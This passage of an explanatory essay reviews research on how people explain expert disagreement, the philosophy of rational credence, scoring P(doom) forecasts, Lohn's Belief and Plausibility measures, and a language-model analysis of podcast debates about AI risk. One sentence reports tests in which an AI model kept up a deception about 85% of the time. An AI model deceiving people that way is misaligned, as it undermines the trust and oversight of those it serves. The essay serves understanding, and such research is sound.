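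Dieckmann and colleagues also describe the low-scoring group as less educated. Scores did rise with education, but the researchers divided the sample by score, so their evidence about education is indirect. It also conflicts with an older Finnish interview study on food additives, in which more educated people favoured self-interest as the explanation for disagreement and less educated people favoured the difficulty of obtaining scientific knowledge.

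The indirect method has other weaknesses. Its results are correlations, so it can't rule out that seeing experts disagree makes people doubt their competence. It also can't detect an explanation that people apply equally to every topic. If participants thought experts in all seven subjects were equally biased, their bias ratings would not predict where they saw more disagreement, even if bias was the explanation they believed most firmly.

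Ratings did not differ significantly between forecasts for the next six months and forecasts for the next 50 years, so people apparently weren't more forgiving of experts for longer-range forecasts. This is mildly relevant to AI forecasts, many of which look decades ahead.

### Interests and values

In *Why do scientists disagree?*, Dieckmann and Johnson (2019) asked 605 Americans to read about a real scientific dispute over sea level rise, marijuana or dark matter, and then rate 30 possible causes of disagreement from "never a cause" to "almost always a cause". A factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike, sorted the causes into three sets. The researchers kept 17 of the items as a scale for later studies.

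- **Process and competence:** scientists use different methods and measuring tools, or differ in experience and ability.
- **Interests and values:** scientists want money, promotion or recognition, or reach conclusions that fit their politics and personal values.
- **Complexity and uncertainty:** the topic is too complex or unpredictable to give clear results.

Participants didn't strongly favour any one of these sets of causes. On the five-point scale, the average ratings for the dispute over sea level rise were 3.51 for process and competence, 3.48 for complexity and uncertainty, and 3.34 for interests and values. People who thought one set was common also tended to think the others were.

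Education was unrelated to the ratings in all three disputes, which is another reason to be careful with the earlier education result. Politics mattered more, at least for sea level rise, where more conservative participants rated all three sets of causes as more common. The correlation was strongest for interests and values, but it was only 0.22.

In a second study, 373 other Americans read about dietary salt or nanotechnology. In the salt group, conservatives and people inclined to believe conspiracy theories thought science less credible, and people who thought science less credible were more likely to blame the dispute on interests and values. Dieckmann and Johnson conclude from the study as a whole that attitudes and worldviews shape these explanations more than knowledge and skill do. Still, the factors they measured together accounted for only 6% to 14% of the variation in how people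 explained the salt dispute.

In an earlier study, Johnson and Dieckmann expected laypeople to treat self-interest and values as separate reasons for scientific disputes, but laypeople rated them alike, as did the 2019 participants. This could matter a lot for AI risk. Suppose a researcher at an AI company plays down the chance of catastrophe because she owns shares in the company. Her colleague gives the same probability as the company's critics but thinks the diseases AI might cure justify the risk. The first researcher's judgement is at fault, while the second disagrees with the critics about which risks are worth taking, and perhaps nobody is mistaken about that. An onlooker who doesn't distinguish interests from values may attribute both researchers' views to bias.

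But the finding does not show that people are unable to make this distinction, because none of the items describes scientists who agree on the facts and want different things. The items about values include statements like "Scientists' views on science are affected by their political beliefs". A scientist who lets her politics decide what she thinks about dark matter is also making an error, so it's unsurprising that people rate political influence much as they rate greed.

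How people explain a disagreement probably also depends on who is disagreeing. Dieckmann and Johnson describe experiments by Thomm and colleagues with highly educated Germans, who put more weight on the scientists' motives when one scientist worked in industry and the other at a university. Many prominent people in the AI risk debate work for companies that build AI, so onlookers may be especially ready to suspect their motives.

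In a study of 184 Israeli university students, these explanations were related to students' beliefs about whether a question has a right answer. Absolutists think knowledge is objective, so one expert must be correct. Multiplists think knowledge is subjective and nobody can say which expert is correct. Evaluativists agree that knowledge is subjective and uncertain but think some claims are better supported than others. The evaluativist position is useful to keep in mind for AI risk because the disagreement task offers no answer that expresses it. An evaluativist may say that two experts could both be right and still think one has a much better case.

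### When people learn that most others disagree with them

People who have their own view on a disputed question also have to decide whether the disagreement should make them doubt it. Oktar and Lombrozo's paths to persistence model (*How Beliefs Persist Amid Controversy*, 2025) describes four ways in which people avoid changing their minds. On the informational path, people think that those who disagree are ignorant, biased or less intelligent. On the ontological path, they think that the issue is subjective or that nobody can know the answer. On the functional path, they avoid the consequences of changing their minds, such as losing friends or their sense of who they are. On the computational path, they have not taken the disagreement in or thought it through.

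Naive realism covers only the informational path. The ontological path is closer to what the disagreement task is meant to measure, because people who think an issue has no right answer have no reason to worry when others answer it differently.

Oktar and Lombrozo had already tested an earlier version of the model in two experiments. In the first, reported in *Mechanisms of Belief Persistence in the Face of Societal Disagreement*, 356 US adults each considered one controversial statement, such as that vaccines do not cause autism or that there is an afterlife. They estimated how many Americans shared their view, then explained in their own words whether the disagreement made them question it. About 86% of all participants, and 94% of those who had an opinion, did not report questioning their view.

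Two coders sorted the explanations of the people who persisted. The table shows the results, along with items that the researchers used in the second experiment, where 354 people rated ready-made reasons. (The names of the paths are the later ones.)

| Path | Share of written explanations | Example of a ready-made reason |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | 27.1% | Those who disagree have less evidence than I do |
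| Ontological | 7.5% | People will never know the answer |
| Functional | 2.6% | Changing my view could damage important relationships |
| Computational | 4.9% | Enough people agree with me that the disagreement doesn't matter |

The coders could not place most of the remaining answers. In 36.9% the meaning was unclear, often because the person had only restated the belief. Another 16.3% said something like "everyone is entitled to their opinion". The coders kept these apart from the ontological answers because people can say this without meaning that every opinion is equally correct. If they did mean that, ontological explanations would be nearly as common as informational ones. Estimates of how often laypeople see disagreement as error rather than legitimate difference therefore depend heavily on how one interprets this phrase.

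The main study had 1,250 participants, matched to the US census on race and sex, and covered 96 issues from science, politics, morality and religion. Participants gave their own view on statements from opinion polls and estimated how many Americans disagreed with them. The researchers then told each participant the real figure for issues on which that participant was in the minority or close to it. On average, participants had underestimated the disagreement by about 25 percentage points.

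Even so, in about 88% of cases participants said that the disagreement did not make them question their view. On a separate measure, about a quarter of responses showed some change of belief, so people seem to change their beliefs more often than they report questioning them. In a supplementary study, Oktar and Lombrozo asked 813 people to choose among four reactions. Most (74%) said that the disagreement did not change their opinion, 13% became neutral until they had more evidence, 7% moved closer to the other side, and 5% moved further away.

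In the main study, the researchers measured only three of the four paths, with two items each. For the informational path, they asked about the other side's evidence and how well that side had processed it. For the ontological path, they asked whether the issue was subjective and whether it was unknowable. For the functional path, they asked how much the belief mattered to the participant personally and socially. They left out the computational path because their earlier items for it had provided little information, and because anyone asked to reflect on a disagreement has already noticed it.

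Participants who thought the other side poorly informed were less likely to question their own view, though this mattered less when they saw the issue as subjective or unknowable. This is plausible, because being better informed wouldn't help someone settle a question that nobody can answer, such as whether there is an afterlife. Across the studies, people relied more on informational explanations for scientific issues and more on ontological ones for religion.

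It's unclear where AI catastrophe would fall. It is a factual matter, like the scientific issues, but nobody can check the answer now, so it is also a little like the afterlife. The ontological path suits such a question poorly because it combines being unknowable with being subjective. Someone who thinks there is a correct answer that nobody can know would score about the same as someone who thinks it is all a matter of opinion. Oktar and Lombrozo have statistical grounds for combining the two items, since people tended to answer them alike, but people might answer them differently when asked about AI.

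How people explained a disagreement was also associated with how they wanted to deal with it. When participants saw an issue as subjective, they were much less willing to talk to people who disagreed with them. They were willing to talk even to people they considered poorly informed when they saw an important issue as objective. This complicates the idea that believing in a right answer makes people closed-minded.

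The more participants saw an issue as objective, the more they favoured having experts resolve disagreement about it, but only if they also saw the issue as trivial. If this also holds for AI catastrophe, persuading the public that the question has a right answer would not be enough to make them want experts to answer it.

People's politics may also partly affect whether they treat a scientific question as having a knowable answer. *Ideological Differences in Paths to Persistence* reports an experiment with 2,000 Americans and 12 controversies, in which liberals and conservatives persisted in their beliefs at similar rates. But conservatives were more likely to defend their controversial scientific views by saying that the issue was subjective or unknowable, while liberals mostly reserved such explanations for religion and morality.

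### The two statements about AI

Two of the 96 issues in the main study concern AI. One is the statement that "having machines with the ability to think for themselves will help the economy". In a 2023 Monmouth University poll, 19% of Americans agreed with it and 73% disagreed. The other is that there will never be a time when AI writes entire news articles. In Monmouth's polling, 24% agreed and 72% disagreed.

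Neither statement is about catastrophe. The one about news articles is a forecast that a single example would refute. The one about the economy is also a forecast, but people could disagree about it because they mean different things by "helping the economy".

The study contains few responses on either AI question, because it included only participants who held the minority view. The 27 who thought that thinking machines would help the economy guessed, on average, that 61% of Americans did not share their view, when the true figure was 81%. The ten who thought that AI would never write whole articles guessed 52%, when the true figure was 76%. Both groups underestimated disagreement about as much as people did on other issues. They were too few to show much about whether people who disagree about AI prefer to call each other ignorant or to call the question subjective.

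Oktar and Lombrozo also used the economy statement in a pilot to test items for the functional path. They compared it with the statement that the Earth is getting warmer mostly because of natural patterns, which about as many Americans reject. They chose the pair because they thought the two issues involved very different social pressures, and the items they adopted did distinguish between them. Two issues can therefore divide the public about equally even though changing one's mind has much worse social consequences on one than on the other. Those consequences could also become worse for AI if people come to treat views on it as a sign of political loyalty.

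### When two estimates count as a disagreement

All of this assumes that people can tell when someone disagrees with them, which is not straightforward with probabilities. If one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3% and another at 30%, both think it probably won't happen, so they could say they agree. They could also say they disagree by 27 percentage points, or by a factor of ten.

Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo, in *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, studied how people judge disagreement. They asked 238 US adults to rate statements from "definitely false" (0) to "definitely true" (100). The participants then saw the ratings of 12 fictional people and judged how much they agreed or disagreed with each person, as well as the person's warmth, competence and bias, among other things.

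People with more extreme ratings treated a given gap between their own rating and another person's as a stronger disagreement. The size of the gap mattered, but a model that also included how far the participant's own rating was from the midpoint predicted the answers much better. Adding whether the other person was more extreme on the same side improved the predictions slightly further. The extremity of the participant's own view also helped to predict the judgements of warmth, competence and bias.

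For P(doom), this would mean that people at 1% and 99%, who are both extreme, might see a 25-point gap as a serious disagreement, while someone at 50% might see it as a modest one. Two people could then differ over how much they disagree. Someone at 2% might think that someone at 40% has lost touch with reality, while the person at 40% might think that the two of them are weighing the evidence a bit differently.

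This is an extrapolation, since the participants rated how true statements were rather than making forecasts. AI risk forecasters may also care more about ratios than most people do, because moving from 0.1% to 3% could change what a government should do more than moving from 40% to 43%. Oktar and colleagues tested whether participants treated differences near the ends of the scale as larger, and found that this predicted their answers less well than extremity did, but people who work with small probabilities every day might answer differently.

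Oktar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may take an extreme rating as a sign that the rater thinks the question has an objectively correct answer, and a middling rating as a sign that the rater is only giving an opinion. On AI risk that inference could easily be wrong, since a forecaster may say 50% because she has no idea which answer is correct.

### From laypeople to experts

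The participants in these studies were members of the public or students, who differ from AI risk specialists in ways that matter here. Specialists probably also explain disagreement by ignorance, bias, complexity and subjectivity, since anyone can use these explanations, but how often they choose each one is much less certain.

The rate at which people keep their view after learning that others disagree is a particularly poor guide to how experts on a panel will respond. Participants in the main study learned what share of the public disagreed with them, but not why. It can be reasonable to ignore that figure on a question like whether antibiotics work against viruses, because most of those who disagree have never studied the matter. A specialist on a panel may learn that other specialists disagree and read their reasons, so she can check whether she or they have missed something.

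In the study by Dieckmann and colleagues, people who scored well on reasoning tests and people who said they knew the subject both connected disagreement with bias. The high scorers also connected it with complexity and randomness. AI experts would probably score well on such tests and would certainly say they know their subject, so they might say the question is hard and also suspect their opponents of bias. The comparison is limited, however, because a layperson who claims to know "some to a lot" about economics is not an economist and has no side of her own to defend in the dispute.

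Dieckmann and colleagues note that scientists often describe disagreement as a normal part of science that helps them find gaps in their knowledge. They also suggest that experts might learn to see bias as more than something that "explains my opponents' positions". They collected no data from experts on this, but they cite research on gravitational wave physicists, who judged one another's credibility partly by crude cues such as nationality, which suggests that experts also sometimes judge the person instead of the argument.

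The social consequences of changing a belief may be worse for experts than for the public. An AI researcher who changes her mind about extinction risk could lose collaborators, funding or a job, while most participants in these studies had little to lose. It would be hard to find out whether this influences her just by asking. When Oktar and Lombrozo asked people directly whether they were keeping a belief because of what they would lose by changing it, almost everybody said no. That question amounted to asking people whether they were biased, so the researchers asked how important the belief was instead.

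Experts also differ in how sure they are of their own estimates. Dieckmann and colleagues describe a study of foodborne illness that distinguished disagreement among confident experts from disagreement among unsure ones. Two AI specialists who estimate a risk at 3% and 30% could be in either situation. If both are confident, each has to explain how the other got it so wrong, whereas if both are unsure, each may think she could have given the other's figure herself on a different day.

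## Can a probability of AI catastrophe be right or wrong?

Suppose two specialists have read the same reports, and one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3% while the other puts it at 30%. Whether either is mistaken depends partly on what a probability is, and philosophers disagree about that.

One view is that a probability only measures how confident someone is. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* treats every P(doom) as a fact about the person who gives it rather than about the world. On this view, it mainly has to be consistent with that person's other degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences. Horowitz, Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2023), in *Are You Now, Or Have You Ever Been, An Impermissivist?*, give the example of a woman who is 80% sure that it is raining in Singapore. It makes little sense to call her credence of 0.8 true or false, but if it is raining, 0.8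 is more accurate than 0.7 and less accurate than 0.9.

On this view, people can still make errors. Someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 and a 3% chance by 2100 is incoherent, because every catastrophe before 2050 is also a catastrophe before 2100. A forecaster can also be badly calibrated, for example if she gives many events a 10% chance and half of them happen. But neither test helps much in choosing between 3% and 30%. Either figure is coherent if the specialist's other probabilities are consistent with it, and calibration is a property of many forecasts, so a single forecast about one century can't be badly calibrated.

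Permissivists deny uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in any given claim. If uniqueness is true and the two specialists have the same evidence, at least one of them has an irrational credence, even if nobody can say which.

### Does the evidence allow only one answer?

Horowitz and Dogramaci, who defend uniqueness in their debate with Schoenfield, think asking "how likely is it?" presupposes a single answer. They imagine a weather forecaster who says there is both a 40% and a 60% chance of showers this afternoon. If people should believe what their evidence makes likely, it is hard to see how two likelihoods could both be correct.

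*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) sets out and then replies to a more elaborate argument by the philosopher Roger White. Applied to AI, it goes roughly like this. Suppose the evidence makes it equally rational to believe that a catastrophe will happen and to believe that it won't. Suppose also that there are two pills, one producing each belief. Someone could study the evidence for months or swallow a pill at random, and she would end up with a rational belief either way. A permissivist therefore seems to have no reason to study the evidence, which is absurd.

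Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence by their own epistemic standards, and that more than one set of standards can be rational. Part of having a set of standards is expecting it to lead to the truth. A pill that changed only the woman's belief might leave her with a belief that her standards reject. A pill that also changed her standards would give her ones she currently trusts less than her own. So she should refuse both pills and read the evidence. She can't justify trusting her standards without relying on them, but Schoenfield points out that defenders of uniqueness can't show that their standards are the only rational ones without relying on those standards either.

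Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, argues that this reply doesn't remove the arbitrariness, although he thinks a different appeal to standards might. The reply also helps an expert more than it helps the people who consult her. Schoenfield allows that the pill and the evidence may look equally good from a neutral standpoint, and a policymaker who has commissioned estimates from both specialists is close to that standpoint. The policymaker may accept that each specialist is entitled to her figure and still not know which to use.

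The case for permissivism starts from examples, such as one Schoenfield borrows from Gideon Rosen, who notes that palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs without obviously being irrational. Drawing on Alvin Goldman's work, defenders of uniqueness could reply that two people hardly ever have exactly the same evidence, since they have lived different lives. Schoenfield finds this implausible for palaeontologists, who can share the relevant evidence in books and papers. She adds that if the layout of grocery stores in Ohio counted as evidence about dinosaurs, nobody could say that palaeontologists have more relevant evidence than anyone else.

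Goldman's point applies better to AI risk. Some specialists have seen unpublished results inside AI companies, while others have spent decades studying how earlier technologies spread. Both kinds of knowledge are relevant, so some of the disagreement may exist only because people know different things. But that probably doesn't explain all of it, because the main arguments for and against catastrophe are public and most of the prominent participants have heard them many times.

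Schoenfield also asks what could make one exact number the rational one. If uniqueness is true, there must be some number of black ravens that is just enough to justify believing that all ravens are black. It's hard to see how any general principle of good reasoning could pick out 28 rather than 27. In the later debate, she asks Horowitz and Dogramaci to consider the claim that it will rain in Honolulu exactly 100 years from now. She doubts that they could name a credence they expect to be more accurate than every alternative. They might answer that there is a correct number they don't know, like the number of gumballs in a machine. She thinks this comparison fails if calling a credence rational is a way of expressing that one expects it to be accurate.

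An AI catastrophe by 2100 is an even harder case than rain in Honolulu, for which we at least have weather records. If Schoenfield is right about Honolulu, it is hard to believe that the evidence about AI supports 4% and rules out 5%. A permissivist can still reject some numbers, for example by saying that the evidence permits anything from 1% to 10% and nothing outside that range.

One objection to permissive ranges of this kind draws on an argument by Ginger Schultheis. Suppose a woman puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and thinks that anything up to about 10% is reasonable too, but isn't sure where the reasonable range begins and ends. Her own figure might fall just outside it, while a figure in the middle would be safe, so she seems to have a reason to move. Bradley (2021), in *Uniqueness and Modesty*, thinks permissivists can block this argument, and that the dispute depends on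 whether people should be certain that their own credences are rational. A woman who was certain that 1% is rational would gain nothing by moving to the middle.

Defenders of uniqueness can also explain why careful people disagree. *A new argument for uniqueness about evidential support* mentions that one party may have made a mistake, or that the evidence may support a single imprecise attitude, such as "somewhere between 3% and 30%", which covers both people's more specific views. *Could've Thought Otherwise* takes a middle position in which the evidence has only one meaning, but reading it is like polling an electorate, where even the best pollsters get slightly different results. That fits a disagreement between 3% and 5% fairly well. It is less convincing for specialists who differ by a factor of a hundred, because good pollsters don't get results that far apart.

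### Aumann's theorem

Disagreement is harder to defend when each person knows what the other thinks. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for an event, then those current probabilities are equal. A prior is the probability a person assigns before taking account of her evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

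One person's probability can be evidence for another person, as an invented example shows. Dana and Eli both start with a 10% probability of AI catastrophe, and each then reads one confidential report about AI safety. If a catastrophe is coming, a report has a 75% chance of being alarming and a 25% chance of being reassuring. If none is coming, these chances are reversed. Dana's report is reassuring, so her probability falls to 3.6%. Eli's is alarming, so his rises to 25%. When they tell each other their probabilities, each can work out whether the other's report was alarming or reassuring without seeing it. If the reports are independent, they cancel out, and both return to 10%.

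Real experts don't fully meet these assumptions. Their estimates may not be common knowledge, since an expert may know another's P(doom) only from a podcast recorded two years ago. She may suspect that he rounded it, adjusted it to suit his audience or has since changed his mind. An expert who attributes her opponents' views to bias, as naive realists do, also won't treat their figures as evidence the way Eli treats Dana's. Conversation can partly fix this. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis later proved that two people with the same prior who keep exchanging and revising their estimates will end up agreeing, at least when there are finitely many possibilities.

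The assumption of a common prior is harder to repair. If Dana had started at 1% and Eli at 50%, the cancelling reports would have returned them to 1% and 50%, and Aumann's theorem would give neither a reason to move. Schoenfield says that a Bayesian can think of a person's epistemic standards as her prior and conditional probabilities. A permissivist can therefore accept the theorem and still think that Dana and Eli are both rational, since they began with different standards. A defender of uniqueness would reply that only one prior is rational, so at least one of them was at fault from the start. Aumann's theorem can't settle this, because it applies only to people who already share a prior.

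### Scoring a forecast after the fact

Forecasters normally compare estimates by scoring each one once the outcome is known. Under the Brier rule, the score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better under both rules.

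Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting her real credence. If she thinks an event is 20% likely and reports a probability *r*, her expected Brier score is 0.2(1 − *r*)² + 0.8*r*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *r* is 0.2.

These rules work well when there are many forecasts to score, but they are much less useful for a single unlikely event. For example, two groups on opposite sides of the debate put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12%.

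| Outcome by 2100 | Rule | Score for 20% | Score for 0.12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Brier | 0.04 | 0.0000014 |
| No catastrophe | Logarithmic | 0.223 | 0.0012 |
| Catastrophe | Brier | 0.64 | 0.998 |
| Catastrophe | Logarithmic | 1.61 | 6.73 |

If there is no catastrophe by the end of the century, the lower estimate gets the better score, but the outcome is only weak evidence in its favour. The group at 20% gave an 80% chance of no catastrophe, and the group at 0.12% gave a 99.88% chance. The outcome is therefore about 1.25 times as likely under the lower estimate (0.9988/0.80). An observer who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be the better one would move from 50% to only about 56% in favour of the lower one.

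She would learn even less before then. If the higher estimate spreads its risk evenly over the years from 2026 to 2100, reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would move her only to about 52%. Favouring the lower estimate by 100 to 1 would take about 21 independent centuries without a catastrophe, but there is only one to observe.

A catastrophe would be far more informative. It would favour the higher estimate by 0.20/0.0012, or about 167 to 1. But if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to work out the score. Whoever is alive in 2100 to compare the two estimates will find that the lower one did better, whichever group reasoned better in 2026. (A catastrophe that kills millions of people and leaves billions alive would not have this problem, which is one reason why the definition matters.)

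Scoring helps even less in choosing among low estimates. If no catastrophe happens, a forecast of 0.012% scores better than one of 0.12% by a factor of only about 1.001, although a tenfold difference in risk could matter a lot to a government. A forecast of 0% would then score best, even if the forecaster had never thought about the question.

These calculations use only whether the catastrophe has happened. By 2050, people will know much more about how AI systems behave and whether safeguards work, and some of that knowledge could be better evidence about the two estimates than survival alone. Forecasters also build track records on questions that resolve within months. A good record is some reason to trust a forecaster's judgement about AI, but it's uncertain how well skill at predicting elections carries over to an event that has never happened.

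### Knowable and random uncertainty

Risk analysts call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from randomness and epistemic when it comes from not knowing something. Before a die is rolled, uncertainty about the result is aleatoric. Once the die has landed under a cup, the uncertainty is epistemic, since anyone who lifted the cup would know the result.

Craig Fox, Gülden Ülkümen and David Tannenbaum found that ordinary people's choice of words tends to reflect this distinction. People are more likely to say "I'm 80% sure" about things that seem knowable, and "there's an 80% chance" about things that seem random. They also tend to give probabilities closer to 0% or 100% when an event seems knowable than when it seems random.

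The disagreement task would not detect this distinction. If two people disagree about how tomorrow's coin toss will land, one of them must be wrong, no matter how random the toss is.

If the pattern extends to AI, two specialists with similar evidence might report very different probabilities. One may think that whether advanced AI is dangerous is a technical question that a good enough researcher could answer now, and so give a probability near 0% or 100%. The other may think the outcome depends on accidents, elections and the decisions of a few executives, and so give one closer to 50%. This is only an inference from research on other subjects, and a specialist who gives an extreme probability might instead have stronger evidence.

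### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that ignorance is the main kind of uncertainty about AI risk and that a single probability is a poor way to express it. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of tests in which an AI model kept up a deception about 85% of the time. That figure describes some randomness in the model's behaviour, but not when a future model would start deceiving people or how society would respond.

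Lohn explains the problem with a six-sided die of which somebody has seen only three sides. One has a star on it and two are blank. Three similar questions about the next roll have different answers:

- **How likely is a star?** One of the three visible sides has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable estimate.
- **How strongly does the evidence support a star?** Only one of the six sides definitely has a star, which gives 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
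- **How far is a star still possible?** Only two sides definitely lack a star, which leaves 4/6. He calls this Plausibility.

Belief and Plausibility differ because three of the die's six sides are unknown. If someone looked at those sides, both figures would equal the probability of a star.

For AI, Lohn suggests recording three numbers that add up to one: confidence that there will be a catastrophe, confidence that there won't be, and ignorance. The triplet for the star die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He derives a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. An expert who says 25% could then mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], if she knows everything relevant and only chance remains, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], if she knows almost nothing. A policymaker might well respond differently to these, perhaps by paying for safeguards in the first case and for research in the second.

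However, converting a triplet into a probability requires an assumption about the unknown part. Lohn's formula in effect assumes that it resembles the known part. If the expert instead divided her ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would give a probability of about 50%. When ignorance is this large, the assumption determines nearly the whole answer.

The same difficulty arises when an analyst combines experts' estimates. Lohn takes two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe, and asks what to do with the remaining 85% and 80%. He uses two standard rules for combining independent evidence, which differ in how they treat conflict. Conflict arises when one expert has some confidence that an outcome will occur and the other has some confidence that it won't. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, while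 Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

| What the analyst takes the remainder to mean | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |

The combined Belief varies about tenfold even though the experts' confidence in a catastrophe stays the same. Lohn acknowledges that the various techniques can give strange results and considers this an important shortcoming. Both rules also treat the experts as independent sources of evidence, so two fairly low figures can combine into 32%. Experts who have read the same articles are not independent, so he recommends combining their estimates with logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average.

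Defenders of single probabilities can reply that a good estimate already allows for ignorance. Suppose each hidden side of the die has a 1/3 chance of having a star. The total chance of rolling a star is then 1/3, with 1/6 from the visible star and 1/6 from the three hidden sides. A single probability is also easier to act on. If a ticket costs $15 and pays $60 when a star comes up, a probability of 1/3 makes it worth $20, so it is a good buy. The ticket would be worth $10 using Belief and $40 using Plausibility, and the buyer would need another rule to choose between them. Governments deciding how much to spend on AI safety have a similar problem.

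Imprecise credences, such as "between 40% and 70%", also face an objection based on accuracy. In the debate with Horowitz and Dogramaci, Schoenfield cites mathematical results which imply, given some plausible assumptions about measuring accuracy, that a person with an imprecise credence will always expect some other state of belief to be at least as accurate as their own. Schoenfield uses these results to defend permissivism, but a defender of precise probabilities could conclude from them that rational credences must be precise. The results don't apply directly to Lohn's proposal, because they concern sets of probabilities and he warns that Belief and Plausibility are not always upper and lower limits on a probability.

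Lohn doesn't claim that his measures are more accurate than probabilities, and he notes that analysts have had far more practice with probabilities. He wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Someone who believes in single probabilities could accept this, since the extra answers would show how much the estimate is likely to change as new evidence comes in.

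Those answers could also change how people understand the AI risk debate. Lohn discusses a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. He shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. His formula converts the triplet [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] to 25% and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] to 0.1%. The groups would then agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the case against it is and how much remains unknown. Lohn thinks the reasons they gave suggest that their Beliefs did differ, but an analyst can't tell by how much without asking them further questions.

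## Is the disagreement about AI risk mainly about facts, forecasts or values?

To learn why two people give different probabilities of catastrophe, a researcher has to look at their reasons. Koçak and colleagues did this for guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, using nearly every episode from April 2018 to March 2026. The interviews typically last two or three hours, and many of the guests build AI systems or write about them. The researchers sorted the guests' premises into the five kinds of claim, then looked for the points where optimists and pessimists disagree.

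### How the comparison works

Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then listed the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, and labelled each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared their answers and made the final decision. The models found 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones.

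Next, the models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, whether or not the two had met. They judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. In those pairs, they looked for clashing premises and sorted each clash into one of the five kinds. Finally, they judged which clashes would disappear if the two speakers settled another one. Koçak and colleagues call the remaining clashes roots.

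LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree on seven points, three of which don't depend on the others. The first is a forecast about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is a causal question about whether well-behaved AI systems could contain rogue ones. The third, which the models classified as factual, is whether the history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies is any evidence about a catastrophe that allows no second chance. The other four disagreements, such as whether anyone can guarantee that an AI system will obey humans, depend on the forecast.

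For each kind of premise, the table gives its share of root disagreements, followed in brackets by its share of all premises for comparison. If people were equally likely to disagree about any premise, the two shares would be about the same.

| Kind of claim | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
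| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definition | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements, and values for only about one in nine. The speakers mentioned facts more than anything else but disagreed about them half as often as one would expect. Within a given topic, optimists and pessimists relied on facts, causal claims, forecasts and values in about the same proportions.

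The debate about jobs is even more about forecasts. Optimists mostly expect new jobs to replace the old ones, as in earlier technological revolutions, while some pessimists think this time will be different because AI can do mental work. But the disagreement between two particular people can differ from the average. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Two of their four root disagreements are causal, including whether the gains will be widely shared, and two are evaluative, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action to help those it harms.

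Values and definitions matter more in the debate about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, says that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doesn't dispute her figures, but he thinks real human interaction is preferable, so a measured drop in loneliness wouldn't change his mind. Across all disagreements in this debate, not only the root ones, values made up 33.4% of disagreements, compared with 25.6% of premises. With only 65 opposing conclusions to compare, the researchers could not rule out that this difference was due to chance.

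### Could the method be missing disagreements about values?

The finding that values play a small part in the existential risk debate depends on how the models identified root disagreements. When Koçak and colleagues counted all disagreements, values made up 16.0% of them, close to their 16.6% share of premises. Speakers therefore disagreed about values roughly as often as that share would predict, but the models classified many of those disagreements as ones that would disappear if the speakers settled something else.

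That judgement is difficult to check because it requires guessing what two people would still disagree about if they agreed on something they have never agreed on. On existential risk, both DeepSeek and Claude matched the final decision about what was a root in 72.5% of cases. When both had found the same disagreement, they agreed more often (84.6%) about which of the five kinds it belonged to. But agreement between models doesn't show that their answers are right, since they may tend to make the same mistakes.

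People checked only the earlier step of extracting the arguments, and not the disagreements. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they compared the arguments with the models' summaries rather than the original interviews.

Some of the labels are debatable. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI systems designed to capture human intimacy work as psychological and social weapons of mass destruction. The models recorded this as a factual premise, though it is also plainly a condemnation, and they labelled his resulting disagreement with Mark Zuckerberg factual too. A value judgement can easily be counted as a fact when the speaker states it as one.

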